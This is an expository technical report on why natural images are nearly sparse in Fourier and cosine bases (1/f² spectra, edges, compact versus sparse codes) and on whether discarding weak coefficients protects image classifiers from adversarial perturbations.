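# Why natural images are nearly sparse in Fourier and cosine bases, and what that sparsity does against adversarial perturbations

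## Images as sums of waves, and the attacks in question

When a natural image, meaning a photograph of an ordinary scene or a similar picture such as scanned handwriting, is written as a sum of broad and fine waves, a small share of the waves accounts for nearly all of the picture and the rest are weak. Random grids of pixels lack this regularity. Engineers have relied on it for decades, and the JPEG format saves space largely by storing the weak waves coarsely or leaving them out. Since about 2016, machine learning researchers have also tried to use it to protect image classifiers, which make mistakes when somebody adds a small, carefully designed disturbance to their input. Several defences discard the weak waves in the hope of removing the disturbance with them.

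### One image, two sets of coordinates

A grey-scale image of d × d pixels is a list of n = d² numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats it as a vector x whose entries are the pixels' brightnesses, each between 0 and 1. A 28 × 28 image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is then a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, and the transforms below apply to each colour channel separately.

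Pixel values are coordinates in one particular basis, the one whose basis images each have a single lit pixel. Other bases describe the same image with n other numbers. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) uses waves. For a square image its coefficients, the weights of the individual waves, are

$$\hat{x}_{j_1,j_2}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{m_1=0}^{d-1}\sum_{m_2=0}^{d-1}x_{m_1,m_2}\,e^{-2\pi i\,(j_1m_1+j_2m_2)/d}.$$

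A DFT basis pattern looks like a set of parallel stripes that shade smoothly from light to dark and back. The pair (j₁, j₂) determines the direction and spacing of the stripes. Each coefficient is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the stripes and whose angle gives their position.

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) does a similar job with real numbers only. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, write it, up to notation, as

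$$V_{j_1,j_2}=N_{j_1}N_{j_2}\sum_{m_1=0}^{d-1}\sum_{m_2=0}^{d-1}x_{m_1,m_2}\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{d}\Big(m_1+\frac12\Big)j_1\right]\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{d}\Big(m_2+\frac12\Big)j_2\right],$$

where both indices run from 0 to d − 1, N₀ = √(1/d), and N_j = √(2/d) for every other j. The inverse transform multiplies each V by the same two cosines and the same two constants and sums over j₁ and j₂, which gives the pixels back exactly.

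The DCT basis pattern (j₁, j₂) is a vertical cosine multiplied by a horizontal one, so it resembles a blurred checkerboard with j₁ half-waves down the image and j₂ across it. The pattern (0, 1) fades from light on one side to dark on the other, and the pattern (d − 1, d − 1) alternates at almost every pixel. The pattern (0, 0) is flat grey, and its weight, the constant coefficient, equals d times the mean brightness of the image.

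With these scaling constants both transforms are orthonormal: the basis patterns have length one and stand at right angles to each other. Changing from pixels to coefficients therefore amounts to a rotation of the coordinate axes (perhaps with a reflection), and a rotation leaves lengths alone. This is Parseval's theorem,

$$\sum_{m}|x_m|^2=\sum_{j}|\hat{x}_j|^2 .$$

An image's energy is its squared length. The transforms preserve energy, so if we delete some coefficients and transform back, the Euclidean error in the pixels equals the length of the deleted part. The transforms are also linear, so the coefficients of an image plus a disturbance are the image's coefficients plus the disturbance's. The disturbance has the same energy whether we measure it in pixels or in coefficients.

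### Exact and approximate sparsity

An image is exactly k-sparse in a basis if at most k of its coefficients differ from zero. Real photographs don't meet that standard, so the working definition allows a remainder. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, split the coefficients into a head, the k largest in absolute value, and a tail, which is everything else. The image is (k, ε)-sparse if

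$$\|\hat{x}_{\text{tail}}\|\le\varepsilon\,\|\hat{x}\| .$$

These are lengths, and energy is length squared, so ε = 0.1 allows the tail to hold up to 1% of the energy. Every image satisfies the definition for some k and ε, so the definition is informative only when k is much smaller than n and ε is small.

The top-k projection of an image keeps the head, sets the tail to zero and transforms back. Take a row of four pixels with brightness 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. Its one-dimensional DCT coefficients are 1.000, 0.538, −0.100 and −0.007. The squares of the brightness values add up to 1.30, and so do the squares of the coefficients. The top-2 projection keeps the first two coefficients and returns the row 0.85, 0.65, 0.35, 0.15. The two deleted coefficients have a combined length of 0.10, compared with 1.14 for the whole row, so the row is (2, 0.09)-sparse. The projection removes half of the coefficients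 but less than 1% of the energy.

A low-pass filter also deletes coefficients, but it keeps a set of low frequencies chosen in advance. On the row above, it gives the same result as a top-k projection. The two might differ on a photograph of a picket fence, because the fence produces a strong coefficient at a fairly high frequency, which the projection would keep and the filter could remove. However, the projection's choice of coefficients depends on the image, including anything an attacker has added to it.

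How quickly ε falls as k grows depends on the decay of the coefficients. Sort them by magnitude, largest first. They follow a power law with exponent p if the j-th largest is at most C·j^(−p) for some constant C. When p exceeds ½, adding up the squares beyond position k gives

$$\|\hat{x}_{\text{tail}}\|\le\frac{C}{\sqrt{2p-1}}\;k^{\frac12-p}.$$

For p = 1, the bound shrinks like 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many coefficients. For p = 2, it shrinks like k^(−3/2), so halving it takes only about 1.6 times as many. At p = ½ or below, the sum of squares can grow without limit as coefficients are added, so the power law no longer guarantees that the few largest coefficients hold most of the energy.

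### Perturbations and budgets

Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering that tiny changes to an image can make a deep network change its answer completely, often with high reported confidence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal definition of an adversarial example as a misclassified input x′ within a small distance of a natural input x. The difference e = x′ − x is the adversarial perturbation, and the largest distance allowed is the perturbation budget. The definition assumes that changes within the budget do not alter the true class.

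Carlini and Wagner define the three distances in common use. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much each one changes. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of e. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so an L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel by up to that amount. Carlini and Wagner note that none of the three perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

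The choice of budget matters for any method that works on coefficients, since only the L2 distance is the same in pixels and in frequencies. On an MNIST digit, a perturbation that uses an L∞ budget of 0.25 on all 784 pixels has an L2 length of 0.25 × 28 = 7. A change to one pixel spreads over nearly all the DCT coefficients, and even a change from black to white alters each one by at most 2/28, or about 0.07. Bafna and colleagues count as L0 attacks the sticker-like alterations that fool road-sign classifiers and the spectacle frames that fool face recognition. Akhtar and Mian report that Su and colleagues claim to have fooled three networks on 70.97% of the tested images by changing one pixel in each.

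In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used a linear classifier to explain why small perturbations are enough to fool a model. The classifier's score is a weighted sum w·x, and a perturbation e changes it by w·e. Under an L∞ budget η (usually written ε, but this report uses ε for the sparsity tolerance), the most damaging perturbation moves every pixel by η in the direction of its weight's sign. This changes the score by ηmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of pixels, so for a fixed budget the change grows with the number of pixels. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its contributions have random signs and largely cancel.

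Their attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method, replaces the weights with the gradient of the loss L, a measure of how badly the output fits the correct label y:

$$x'=x+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method perturbs an image in a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with a step size of η = 0.25 to raise the error of a logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s in MNIST from 1.6% to 99%.

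Projected gradient descent repeats smaller steps of size α and, after each one, pulls the image back inside the budget, an operation written Π:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big).$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. That conjecture is a large part of why the method became a standard test.

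Researchers testing a defence report its clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images, and its robust accuracy, which is accuracy when an attacker may perturb each image within a stated budget. Strictly, robust accuracy refers to the worst perturbation within the budget, but Carlini and colleagues point out that computing the worst case exactly is usually intractable. Researchers therefore report accuracy under the attacks they tried, which is equal to or higher than the true robust accuracy.

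### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters. A black-box attacker doesn't, and may only be able to submit images and read the outputs, or to practise on a substitute model. If a defence processes images before classification, it also matters whether the attacker knows about the processing, since an attacker could have every weight of the network and not know that the images are compressed first.

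Carlini and colleagues call an attacker who is unaware of the defence "zero-knowledge", and they see no justification for studying this setting. In their view, resisting such an attacker is a bare minimum that does not show how the defence will fare afterwards. Their standard is the adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of it and restricted only by the threat model. When the defence is compression, the unaware attacker computes a perturbation against the bare network, and the defence then compresses the perturbed image. The adaptive attacker treats compression and network as one function and searches for a perturbation that still works after compression.

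That search can fail because compression usually involves rounding. Small changes to a number usually don't change its rounded value, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere and gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker aware of the problem may get around it by querying the model for labels or choosing a different loss function. High accuracy under plain projected gradient descent is therefore weak evidence that a defence of this type works.

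### The claim

The case for using sparsity as a defence depends on two claims, that natural images concentrate their energy in a few coefficients and that adversarial perturbations don't. If both hold, discarding the small coefficients should remove most of the perturbation and keep the image.

*Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018) argues that small changes to many inputs add up to a large change in the output, and that projecting the input onto a lower-dimensional subspace limits how much can add up. The paper counts JPEG compression among the defences that already use sparsity implicitly. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) describes the ideal case, in which the clean image is exactly k-sparse, so the top-k projection leaves it unchanged, and the perturbation is too weak to change which k coefficients are the largest. The classifier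 then receives the clean image plus only the part of the perturbation that lies along those k patterns. If the perturbation's energy were spread evenly over all n coefficients, keeping one in 25 of them would leave 4% of its energy and a fifth of its length.

But the even spread is an assumption about the perturbation, and it doesn't follow from any fact about images. Two perturbations of the four-pixel row, both with L∞ size 0.05 and Euclidean length 0.1, illustrate this.

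| | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image: 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.538 | −0.100 | −0.007 |
| Perturbation: +0.05, −0.05, +0.05, −0.05 | 0 | 0.038 | 0 | 0.092 |
| Perturbation: +0.05, +0.05, −0.05, −0.05 | 0 | 0.092 | 0 | −0.038 |

The top-2 projection keeps coefficients 0 and 1 in both cases. It removes about 85% of the alternating perturbation's energy but only about 15% of the smooth one's. An attacker who knows about the projection would prefer the smooth perturbation if it also fools the classifier.

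The condition that the largest coefficients stay the largest can also fail. Bafna and colleagues observe that a single pixel with an extremely high value leaks into the top-k coefficients, leaving the projection far from the original image. They designed a separate recovery algorithm for that case.

So the second part of the claim needs its own evidence about where perturbations lie and where an attacker could choose to put them, which can differ. Guo and colleagues write that attacks searching the full pixel space end almost exclusively in high-frequency perturbations, but they also found that adversarial perturbations are abundant among the low frequencies.

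## Why a few frequencies carry most of an image's energy

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and the similarity fades slowly with distance. Low-frequency waves, which also change slowly across the image, therefore account for most of its energy.

### Correlated neighbours and the cosine basis

Take a row of N pixels, subtract the average brightness, and suppose that each pixel equals ρ times the pixel before it plus a fresh random amount, scaled so that every pixel has variance 1. This is a first-order Markov process: a pixel depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate neighbour. The correlation between pixels i and j is then

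$$R_{ij}=\rho^{|i-j|}.$$

The coefficient of a basis pattern u has variance uᵀRu, and in any orthonormal basis the N variances add up to N. Bases differ in how unevenly they divide that total. The eigenvectors of R divide it most unevenly, and changing to that basis is called the Karhunen–Loève transform (KLT). Unser explains in *On the Approximation of the Discrete Karhunen-Loeve Transform for Stationary Processes* that the KLT's coefficients are uncorrelated and that, for every m, keeping the m coefficients with the largest variance leaves the smallest mean squared error. Unser also notes that if the statistics are the same all along the row, the pixels themselves are the worst coordinates, because they all have the same variance and no pixel is a better choice to drop than another.

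The trouble with the KLT is practical. Wang and Mukherjee point out that it depends on the signal and has no fast algorithm, and they credit a 1974 article by Ahmed and colleagues with the fixed substitute, the DCT. The reason cosines work so well shows up in the inverse of R, which is almost empty. Multiplied by 1 − ρ², it has −ρ next to the diagonal, 1 + ρ² on the diagonal (but 1 at the two ends) and zeros elsewhere. We can split it into three parts:

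$$(1-\rho^2)R^{-1}=\rho\,T+(1-\rho)^2 I+\rho(1-\rho)E.$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and E is zero except for a 1 in the first and last places on the diagonal. T takes second differences: away from the ends, it replaces each entry v_m of a row by 2v_m − v_{m−1} − v_{m+1}. Applied to the DCT pattern v_m = cos[π(m + ½)j/N], it gives

$$2v_m-v_{m-1}-v_{m+1}=\Big(2-2\cos\frac{\pi j}{N}\Big)v_m ,$$

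which is the same pattern times a number. This holds at the ends too. The half-pixel offset makes the cosine symmetric about the border, so the missing neighbour would equal the end pixel, and T has a 1 there in place of the 2. The DCT patterns are therefore exact eigenvectors of T, and adding a multiple of I doesn't disturb them. Only E does, and its weight ρ(1 − ρ) vanishes as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 0.95 the whole discrepancy is 0.0475 in two entries of the matrix. Since a matrix and its inverse have the same eigenvectors, the DCT is very nearly the KLT of a strongly correlated row.

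Unser separately proves that the performance gap between the DCT and the KLT goes to zero as the row length N grows, for any process with the same statistics throughout, Markov or not. Practical blocks are short, so the high-correlation limit is more relevant than the long-row limit.

For eight pixels with ρ = 0.95, the variance of the constant coefficient is

$$\frac18\sum_{i,j}0.95^{|i-j|}\approx 7.02,$$

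out of a total of 8, or 88%. The KLT's best single pattern does better by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The next DCT coefficient, a half-wave from one end of the row to the other, holds 7.2%, and the one after that 2.2%, which leaves under 3% for the remaining five. Independent pixels would give each coefficient 12.5%. The DFT has the same constant coefficient but does a little worse afterwards, with 95.7% of the variance in its first three coefficients compared with 97.2% for the DCT. It treats the row as if its last pixel sat next to its first, so a row that brightens steadily from left to right contains an artificial jump.

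If correlations multiply in the same way down the columns, the shares of variance multiply too. The constant coefficient of an 8 × 8 block then holds 77% of the variance, and the four lowest-frequency coefficients out of 64 hold about 90%.

Whether a correlation of 0.95 between neighboring pixels is realistic depends on the picture. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, measured how well one pixel predicts the pixel above or below it in photographs of a New Jersey wood. The typical error was nearly 70% of the pixels' variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. At that value, the constant coefficient of an eight-pixel row holds only about half the variance. Foliage is a hard case, though, and using all eight surrounding pixels reduced the error to about 50%.

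The Markov model also underestimates the correlation between distant pixels. With a neighbour correlation of 0.7, it predicts that the correlation between pixels 16 apart is less than 1% of the correlation between neighbours. Ruderman found that the slope of the best prediction fell only as the distance to the power −0.31, which leaves over 40% of the neighbour value at 16 pixels. When he replaced the pixels by averages over blocks of N × N, the standard deviation fell roughly as N^(−0.2), so blocks of 32 × 32 still had half the standard deviation of single pixels, compared with one thirty-second if the pixels had been independent.

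### The 1/f² law

Pixel correlations that fade slowly with distance correspond to strong low frequencies, because the power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the correlation as a function of pixel separation. The power spectrum gives the average squared size of the Fourier coefficients at each spatial frequency f, the number of light-dark cycles across the image. For photographs, power falls approximately as 1/f^α, with α near 2.

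Ruderman traces the observation to a 1957 paper by Deriugin on television signals. Other researchers rediscovered it in 1978 and 1987. For one of the 1987 papers, *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, Field photographed six scenes without buildings or roads in England and Greece, digitised them at 256 × 256 pixels and corrected for camera blur. In all six, wave amplitude fell with frequency f roughly as 1/f, so power fell roughly as 1/f². He called this description "by no means perfect" and said that a field of grass and the night sky would not fit it. He also warned that six images could not prove anything.

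Larger collections of images have upheld the power law, but the exponent varies with the scene. For *Statistics of Natural Images*, Ruderman and Bialek took 70 photographs in the woods with two focal lengths, which let them measure the spectrum over about 2.5 powers of ten in frequency. They fitted an exponent of 2 − η with η = 0.19 ± 0.01, or about 1.81. That small error bar applies only to the average over one wood in springtime. Ruderman reports η ≈ −0.3 for beach images, an exponent of about 2.3.

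Individual pictures vary more. Reinhard, Shirley and Troscianko (2001), in *Natural image statistics for computer graphics*, give the average slope for the van Hateren database of just over 4,000 calibrated outdoor photographs as 1.87, with a standard deviation of 0.43. One standard deviation either side of that average spans 1.44 to 2.30, a wide range for an exponent. Their own check on 133 of the images gave a slope of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Van der Schaaf (1998), in *Natural image statistics and visual processing*, also found that total power and its fall with frequency both vary considerably from image to image, and between orientations within an image.

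In Ruderman's images of woods, power is highest for horizontal and vertical waves. Reinhard and colleagues mention the horizon and tree trunks as likely causes. This orientation bias suits the DCT fairly well, because DCT patterns with one zero index are exactly horizontal or vertical stripes.

### Where the exponent might come from

Field derived the value 2 from a symmetry. Suppose that a scene's statistics don't depend on how far away the viewer stands. Moving to twice the distance halves the size of everything in the picture and so doubles every frequency, and the energy that lay between 2 and 4 cycles now lies between 4 and 8. If the statistics are nevertheless unchanged, those two bands must have had equal energy all along. The number of coefficients in a thin ring of the frequency plane grows with its circumference, 2πf, so with power g(f) per coefficient the condition is

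$$\int_{f_0}^{nf_0} g(f)\,2\pi f\,df=\text{the same for every }f_0 ,$$

and only g(f) proportional to 1/f² satisfies it. A band from f to 2f is an octave, so a 1/f² spectrum has equal energy in every octave.

Good evidence supports the symmetry itself. Ruderman and Bialek averaged their images over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels on a side and found that the histogram of contrasts kept the same shape, apart from its width. Huang's *Statistics of Natural Images and Models* also reports near scale invariance in large calibrated datasets. The symmetry doesn't strictly require an exponent of 2, because any exponent 2 − η is possible if the contrast may also change by a constant factor at each change of scale. The scaling isn't exact, either. Ruderman's block averages imply a value of η about twice the one in his spectrum, a mismatch he calls "something of a mystery" and tentatively attributes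 to the differences between orientations.

Scale invariance mostly restates the regularity, because it doesn't explain why scenes are scale-invariant. Ruderman suggests that objects can be at any distance from the camera, so no angular size is special. This can't be the whole explanation, because van Hateren cites similar spectra in satellite images of the earth's surface, where everything is at nearly the same distance. In those images, the range of scales has to come from the sizes of the features themselves.

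Another explanation starts from the fact that opaque objects hide one another. In a picture made entirely of uniform patches, each with an independently chosen brightness, two pixels are correlated only if they fall on the same patch, and the correlation at distance d is the probability that they do. If that probability falls as d^(−η) for some small positive η, the Fourier transform gives a power spectrum of 1/f^(2−η), the form that Ruderman and Bialek fitted. The exponent then depends on how common visible patches of different sizes are.

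An image's 1/f² power spectrum depends on the sizes of the objects in it as well as on their edges. A single step from dark to light has a 1/f² spectrum in one dimension, but in an image, a long straight edge has all its power on one line through the frequency plane, perpendicular to the edge. When edges run in all directions, that power is spread around circles whose circumference grows with f, so the spectrum falls as 1/f³. A picture of equal-sized discs follows 1/f³ at high frequencies, which is too steep for most photographs. A 1/f² spectrum requires many more small discs than large ones. If the discs' brightness adds where they overlap, the number needed at radius r falls as 1/r³, which is the only size distribution that looks the same from every distance.

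These explanations can be combined. Edges make the spectrum steep, a wide range of object sizes makes it shallower, and scale invariance describes the balance between the two. Computer graphics offers some support for the emphasis on objects. Reinhard and colleagues measured average slopes of 1.92 and 1.97 in two sets of rendered pictures, and argue that the slope depends more on a scene's geometry than on how its light is simulated. But we can't identify the cause from a fitted slope alone. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (Koroteev and Aistov, 2022) reproduced the slope qualitatively with a dynamic model driven by two types of source.

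### What an exact 1/f² spectrum amounts to

If a 256 × 256 pixel image has a spectrum of exactly 1/f² from 1 to 128 cycles per image, each of the seven octaves in that range contains one seventh of the variance. This calculation excludes the mean brightness and the corners of the frequency plane, beyond 128 cycles. The lowest octave, from 1 to 2 cycles, has only about ten coefficients, while the highest, from 64 to 128, has three quarters of all the coefficients in the range.

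The share of the variance below frequency f is ln f / ln 128, which reaches one half at f = √128, or about 11 cycles. The number of coefficients below f grows as f², so half of the variance lies in (11.3/128)² of the coefficients, which is about 0.8%, or roughly 400 waves out of 51,000.

The second half of the variance takes many more coefficients to capture. Reaching 90% means including frequencies up to 128^0.9, or 79 cycles, and 38% of the coefficients lie below that. The top octave contains a seventh of the variance, so reaching 90% requires some of its coefficients, which are numerous and individually weak.

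The result is sensitive to the exponent.

| Exponent α | Where it occurs | Coefficients for half the variance | Coefficients for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent random pixels | 50% | 90% |
| 1.44 | One standard deviation below the van Hateren average | 11% | 70% |
| 1.81 | Woods | 2.3% | 52% |
| 2.00 | The exact 1/f² law | 0.8% | 38% |
| 2.30 | Beach; one standard deviation above the van Hateren average | 0.15% | 15% |

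Small changes in α near 2 matter so much because they determine whether each further octave of resolution adds more or less variance than the last. If the coefficients are numbered from the lowest frequency up, the j-th lies at a frequency proportional to √j, so when power falls as 1/f^α, magnitude falls as j^(−α/4). At α = 2 the decay exponent p = α/4 is ½, the borderline case in which every octave adds the same variance. Each octave adds less than the last for a beach at p ≈ 0.57 and more for the woods at p ≈ 0.45.

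Such percentages also depend on resolution. For a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image that follows the same law up to 512 cycles, half of the variance lies in 0.2% of the coefficients, and 90% of the variance lies in 29% of them. The finer grid adds many weak coefficients, so the strong ones are a smaller fraction of the total.

All of these figures are pessimistic because they assign every coefficient the average power at its frequency. They therefore describe a low-pass filter, and a top-k projection of a real image would keep more of its energy with the same number of coefficients.

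### The effect of the mean brightness

The calculation above left out the constant coefficient, and putting it back changes the picture dramatically. Pixel values in ordinary files run from 0 to 255. Suppose that an image has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 60. Its energy per pixel is

$$120^2+60^2=14{,}400+3{,}600=18{,}000,$$

and the constant coefficient accounts for 14,400 of that, or 80%. One number out of 65,536 holds four fifths of the energy.

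Counting the constant coefficient makes any target stated as a share of total energy much easier to meet. Keeping 90% of the total then requires only the constant coefficient and half of the variance. With a 1/f² spectrum, the share of coefficients needed falls from 38% to 0.8%, although the image contains the same detail. Adding 40 to every pixel, provided that none hits the upper limit, would raise the constant's share to 88% and make the image look even sparser. The effect is largest for low-contrast scenes. Ruderman and Bialek's images of woods had a typical contrast of about 30%, and if the standard deviation is 30% of the mean, the constant coefficient holds about 92% of the energy.

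The same caution applies to (k, ε)-sparsity, because ε measures the tail relative to the whole image, including its mean. In the example, ε = 0.1 allows the tail 1% of the energy, which is 180 per pixel, or 5% of the variance. A low-pass filter would need to keep 62% of the coefficients to meet that limit. If the mean were subtracted first, the tail could hold only 1% of the variance, and the filter would need 91%. Researchers who study the spectrum usually remove the mean. Reinhard and colleagues subtract it before they transform, and Ruderman and Bialek measure contrast relative to a reference level that makes each image's average zero.

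This effect is separate from the 88% in the eight-pixel row. That process had mean zero, and its constant coefficient was large because the average of a short row varies a good deal across an image. Over a whole image, those variations are part of the low frequencies.

### Compact and sparse

The falling power spectrum of photographs means that their low-frequency coefficients are large on average. Because these are the same coefficients in every image, a code can keep a small set chosen in advance. Such codes are compact, and Field describes the KLT as a code of this kind.

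In a sparse code, only a few coefficients matter in a given image, and which ones matter varies between images. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) defines sparseness by the histogram of a coefficient's values over many images. The histogram should have a high peak at zero and heavy tails, meaning that the coefficient is usually close to zero but occasionally very large.

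Heavy tails in the distribution of coefficient values concentrate the energy further, in a way the power spectrum doesn't show. If a large set of coefficients all have the same average power, their spectrum is flat. The largest tenth of them still hold 44% of the energy if the values follow a Gaussian distribution, and 60% if they follow a double exponential, which has a sharper peak and longer tails.

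Photographs have such tails. Ruderman and Bialek applied a 2 × 2 pixel filter to their images and found that its output followed an almost exactly exponential distribution over a nearly 10,000-fold range of probability. Even averages of about a thousand pixels weren't Gaussian, although they would have been if the pixels were independent. Ruderman attributes this to images being a patchwork of regions where contrast varies little and regions where it varies a lot. When he and Bialek divided the contrast at each point by the standard deviation of the contrast around it, the histogram became nearly Gaussian.

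The power spectrum doesn't capture this because it records the strength of each wave but not its phase, the position of its stripes. Olshausen and Field give the example of a step edge, where waves of many frequencies line up so that they reinforce one another at the edge and cancel elsewhere. Shuffling their positions at random leaves the power spectrum unchanged but turns the edge into a cloudy texture. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, proposes that the phases contain the structure that makes sparse coding possible.

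Whether phase affects an image's sparsity depends on the basis. Shuffling the phases of a whole image's Fourier coefficients leaves their magnitudes unchanged, so the k largest hold the same energy and the image is equally sparse in that basis. Phase alignment matters when each basis pattern covers only part of the image, as when JPEG applies the DCT to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. In the original photograph, most of the fine-scale energy falls in blocks that contain edges or texture, and a block of plain sky needs little beyond its constant coefficient. In the shuffled version, the energy at each frequency is spread about evenly across the blocks.

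Field's 1987 paper tested how large the patterns should be. He began with an artificial image of isolated dots covering 1% of the pixels, for which the pixel basis is ideal and nearly every Fourier coefficient is needed. His second artificial image was a sum of ten waves, which takes only ten of the 65,536 Fourier coefficients but a large share of the pixels. He then described six photographs with patches of waves, ranging from short ripples that cover a wide band of frequencies to long wave trains that cover a narrow one, and measured how much of the variance the most active patches captured. For nearly all the photographs, the best bandwidth was between 0.5 and 1.5 octaves, which corresponds to a ripple with only a few cycles. He left out frequencies below 24 cycles, so the strong low frequencies didn't produce this result. The later paper repeated the comparison on 55 calibrated scenes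 using kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. Kurtosis again peaked at bandwidths like those of cells in the visual cortex of mammals.

Photographs thus fall between the dots and the waves, and neither pixels nor whole-image waves describe them most sparsely. Olshausen and Field had a computer search for a basis that could reconstruct images accurately with few active coefficients. From patches of 12 × 12 pixels, it found 144 patterns, most of them small and oriented, and each confined to a band of frequencies. When they instead calculated the principal components of 8 × 8 patches, which form the KLT basis, the patterns extended over the whole patch, and the first few could produce only blurry images.

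A low-pass filter uses only compactness, while a top-k projection in blocks can also use sparsity, because it keeps strong high-frequency coefficients at an edge and drops the same coefficients in a patch of sky. In the code that Field matched to the 1/f² spectrum, nothing can be discarded in advance, because every type of pattern is equally likely to be active and only the image determines which ones are.

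## How sparse photographs and handwritten digits are

The 1/f² law describes the average strength of each wave across many photographs. The number of coefficients a single picture needs depends largely on its edges, because it takes many smooth waves to add up to a sudden change in brightness.

### Real jumps and false ones

Let f be the brightness along a row of pixels, with the row scaled to length 2π. The Fourier transform treats the row as one period of a pattern that repeats forever. If f is smooth except for a single jump of height J, integrating the formula for the j-th coefficient by parts gives, for large j,

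$$|\hat f_j|\approx\frac{|J|}{2\pi j}.$$

When the brightness jumps, the coefficients fall only as 1/j, so the 100th is still 1/10 the size of the 10th. If the brightness is continuous and only its slope jumps, by an amount S, a second integration by parts gives coefficients of size |S|/(2πj²), and the 100th is 1/100 the size of the 10th. In the earlier notation, p = 1 for a jump in brightness and p = 2 for a jump in slope.

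Strang (1999) remarks in *The Discrete Cosine Transform* that an image's left boundary "seldom has anything to do with the right boundary". The artificial jump between them slows the decay of the Fourier coefficients to 1/j, even in a row with no edge in it, and causes ripples near the border, which engineers call ringing.

The DCT implicitly reflects the row at its border before repeating it, so the brightness is continuous there and only the slope can jump. For smooth data whose opposite ends don't match, the Fourier coefficients decay as 1/j and the cosine coefficients as 1/j², where j is the frequency index (Saito and Remy, 2005, *The Polyharmonic Local Sine Transform*).

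MIT's lecture handout *Discrete Cosine Transform* (2025) illustrates the difference between the cosine and Fourier bases with a ramp of eight pixels. If the brightness values are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7, the first cosine pattern, a single half-wave, holds 98.8% of the energy left after removing the mean. The strongest Fourier wave holds 65% and takes two coefficients to describe. Even the weakest of the seven remaining Fourier coefficients holds 4.8%, so deleting any of them visibly damages even this simple row.

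Reflection does not remove real edges, which produce 1/j decay in both transforms. A whole photograph has many edges and only four borders, so the choice between the two transforms makes a modest difference. The choice matters more when an encoder cuts the picture into small blocks, because many blocks contain no edge and the Fourier transform would add a false one to each.

Cutting an image into blocks slows the decay of its coefficients even with cosines, because the slope still jumps at every block border. Saito and Remy reduce this effect by subtracting from each block a smooth surface that matches the block's brightness along its border. If the block contains no edge, the sine coefficients of the remainder fall as 1/j³ or faster.

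### What an edge costs in two dimensions

In an image, brightness jumps along a whole curve, so the number of coefficients needed depends on how well the basis patterns fit curves. Mathematicians usually study this with cartoon-like images, made of smooth regions separated by smooth edges. They keep the M largest coefficients and ask how fast the squared error, the energy of everything left out, shrinks as M grows. In *Curvelets*, Candès and Donoho compare three fixed systems of patterns on this test.

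| Patterns | Size of the N-th largest coefficient | Squared error with M terms | Squared error after quadrupling M | Increase in M needed to halve ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier waves | N^(−3/4) | M^(−1/2) | One half | 16 times |
| Wavelets | N^(−1) | M^(−1) | One quarter | 4 times |
| Curvelets, ignoring logarithms | N^(−3/2) | M^(−2) | One sixteenth | 2 times |

The Fourier rate follows from the spectrum of a disc. The disc's coefficients fall with frequency as f^(−3/2), so their power falls as 1/f³, the law for edges that run in all directions. About R² coefficients lie below frequency R, so the N-th largest has a frequency near √N and a size of about N^(−3/4). The squares of all the coefficients after the M-th largest therefore add up to about M^(−1/2).

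Wavelets are short ripples, each confined to one place and one scale. If we divide the picture into squares of side 2^(−s), about 2^s of them touch the edge, and each of those has a wavelet coefficient of about 2^(−s). The coefficients away from the edge are negligible, so the N-th largest coefficient is about 1/N.

In one dimension, wavelets do far better than this. A jump in a row of n pixels is a single point, and only a few wavelets at each scale overlap it, so describing it takes a number of wavelets proportional to log n. An edge in an image is a continuous line of such points, and the number of wavelets that overlap it doubles at every finer scale.

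Curvelets are long and thin and come in many orientations. *A Panorama on Multiscale Geometric Representations* gives their scaling rule as width = length², so the finest ones are needle-shaped and lie along the edge. A curvelet of width w has length √w, so about 1/√w of them cover an edge that would need 1/w wavelets. Each has a coefficient of about w^(3/4), so the N-th largest coefficient is about N^(−3/2).

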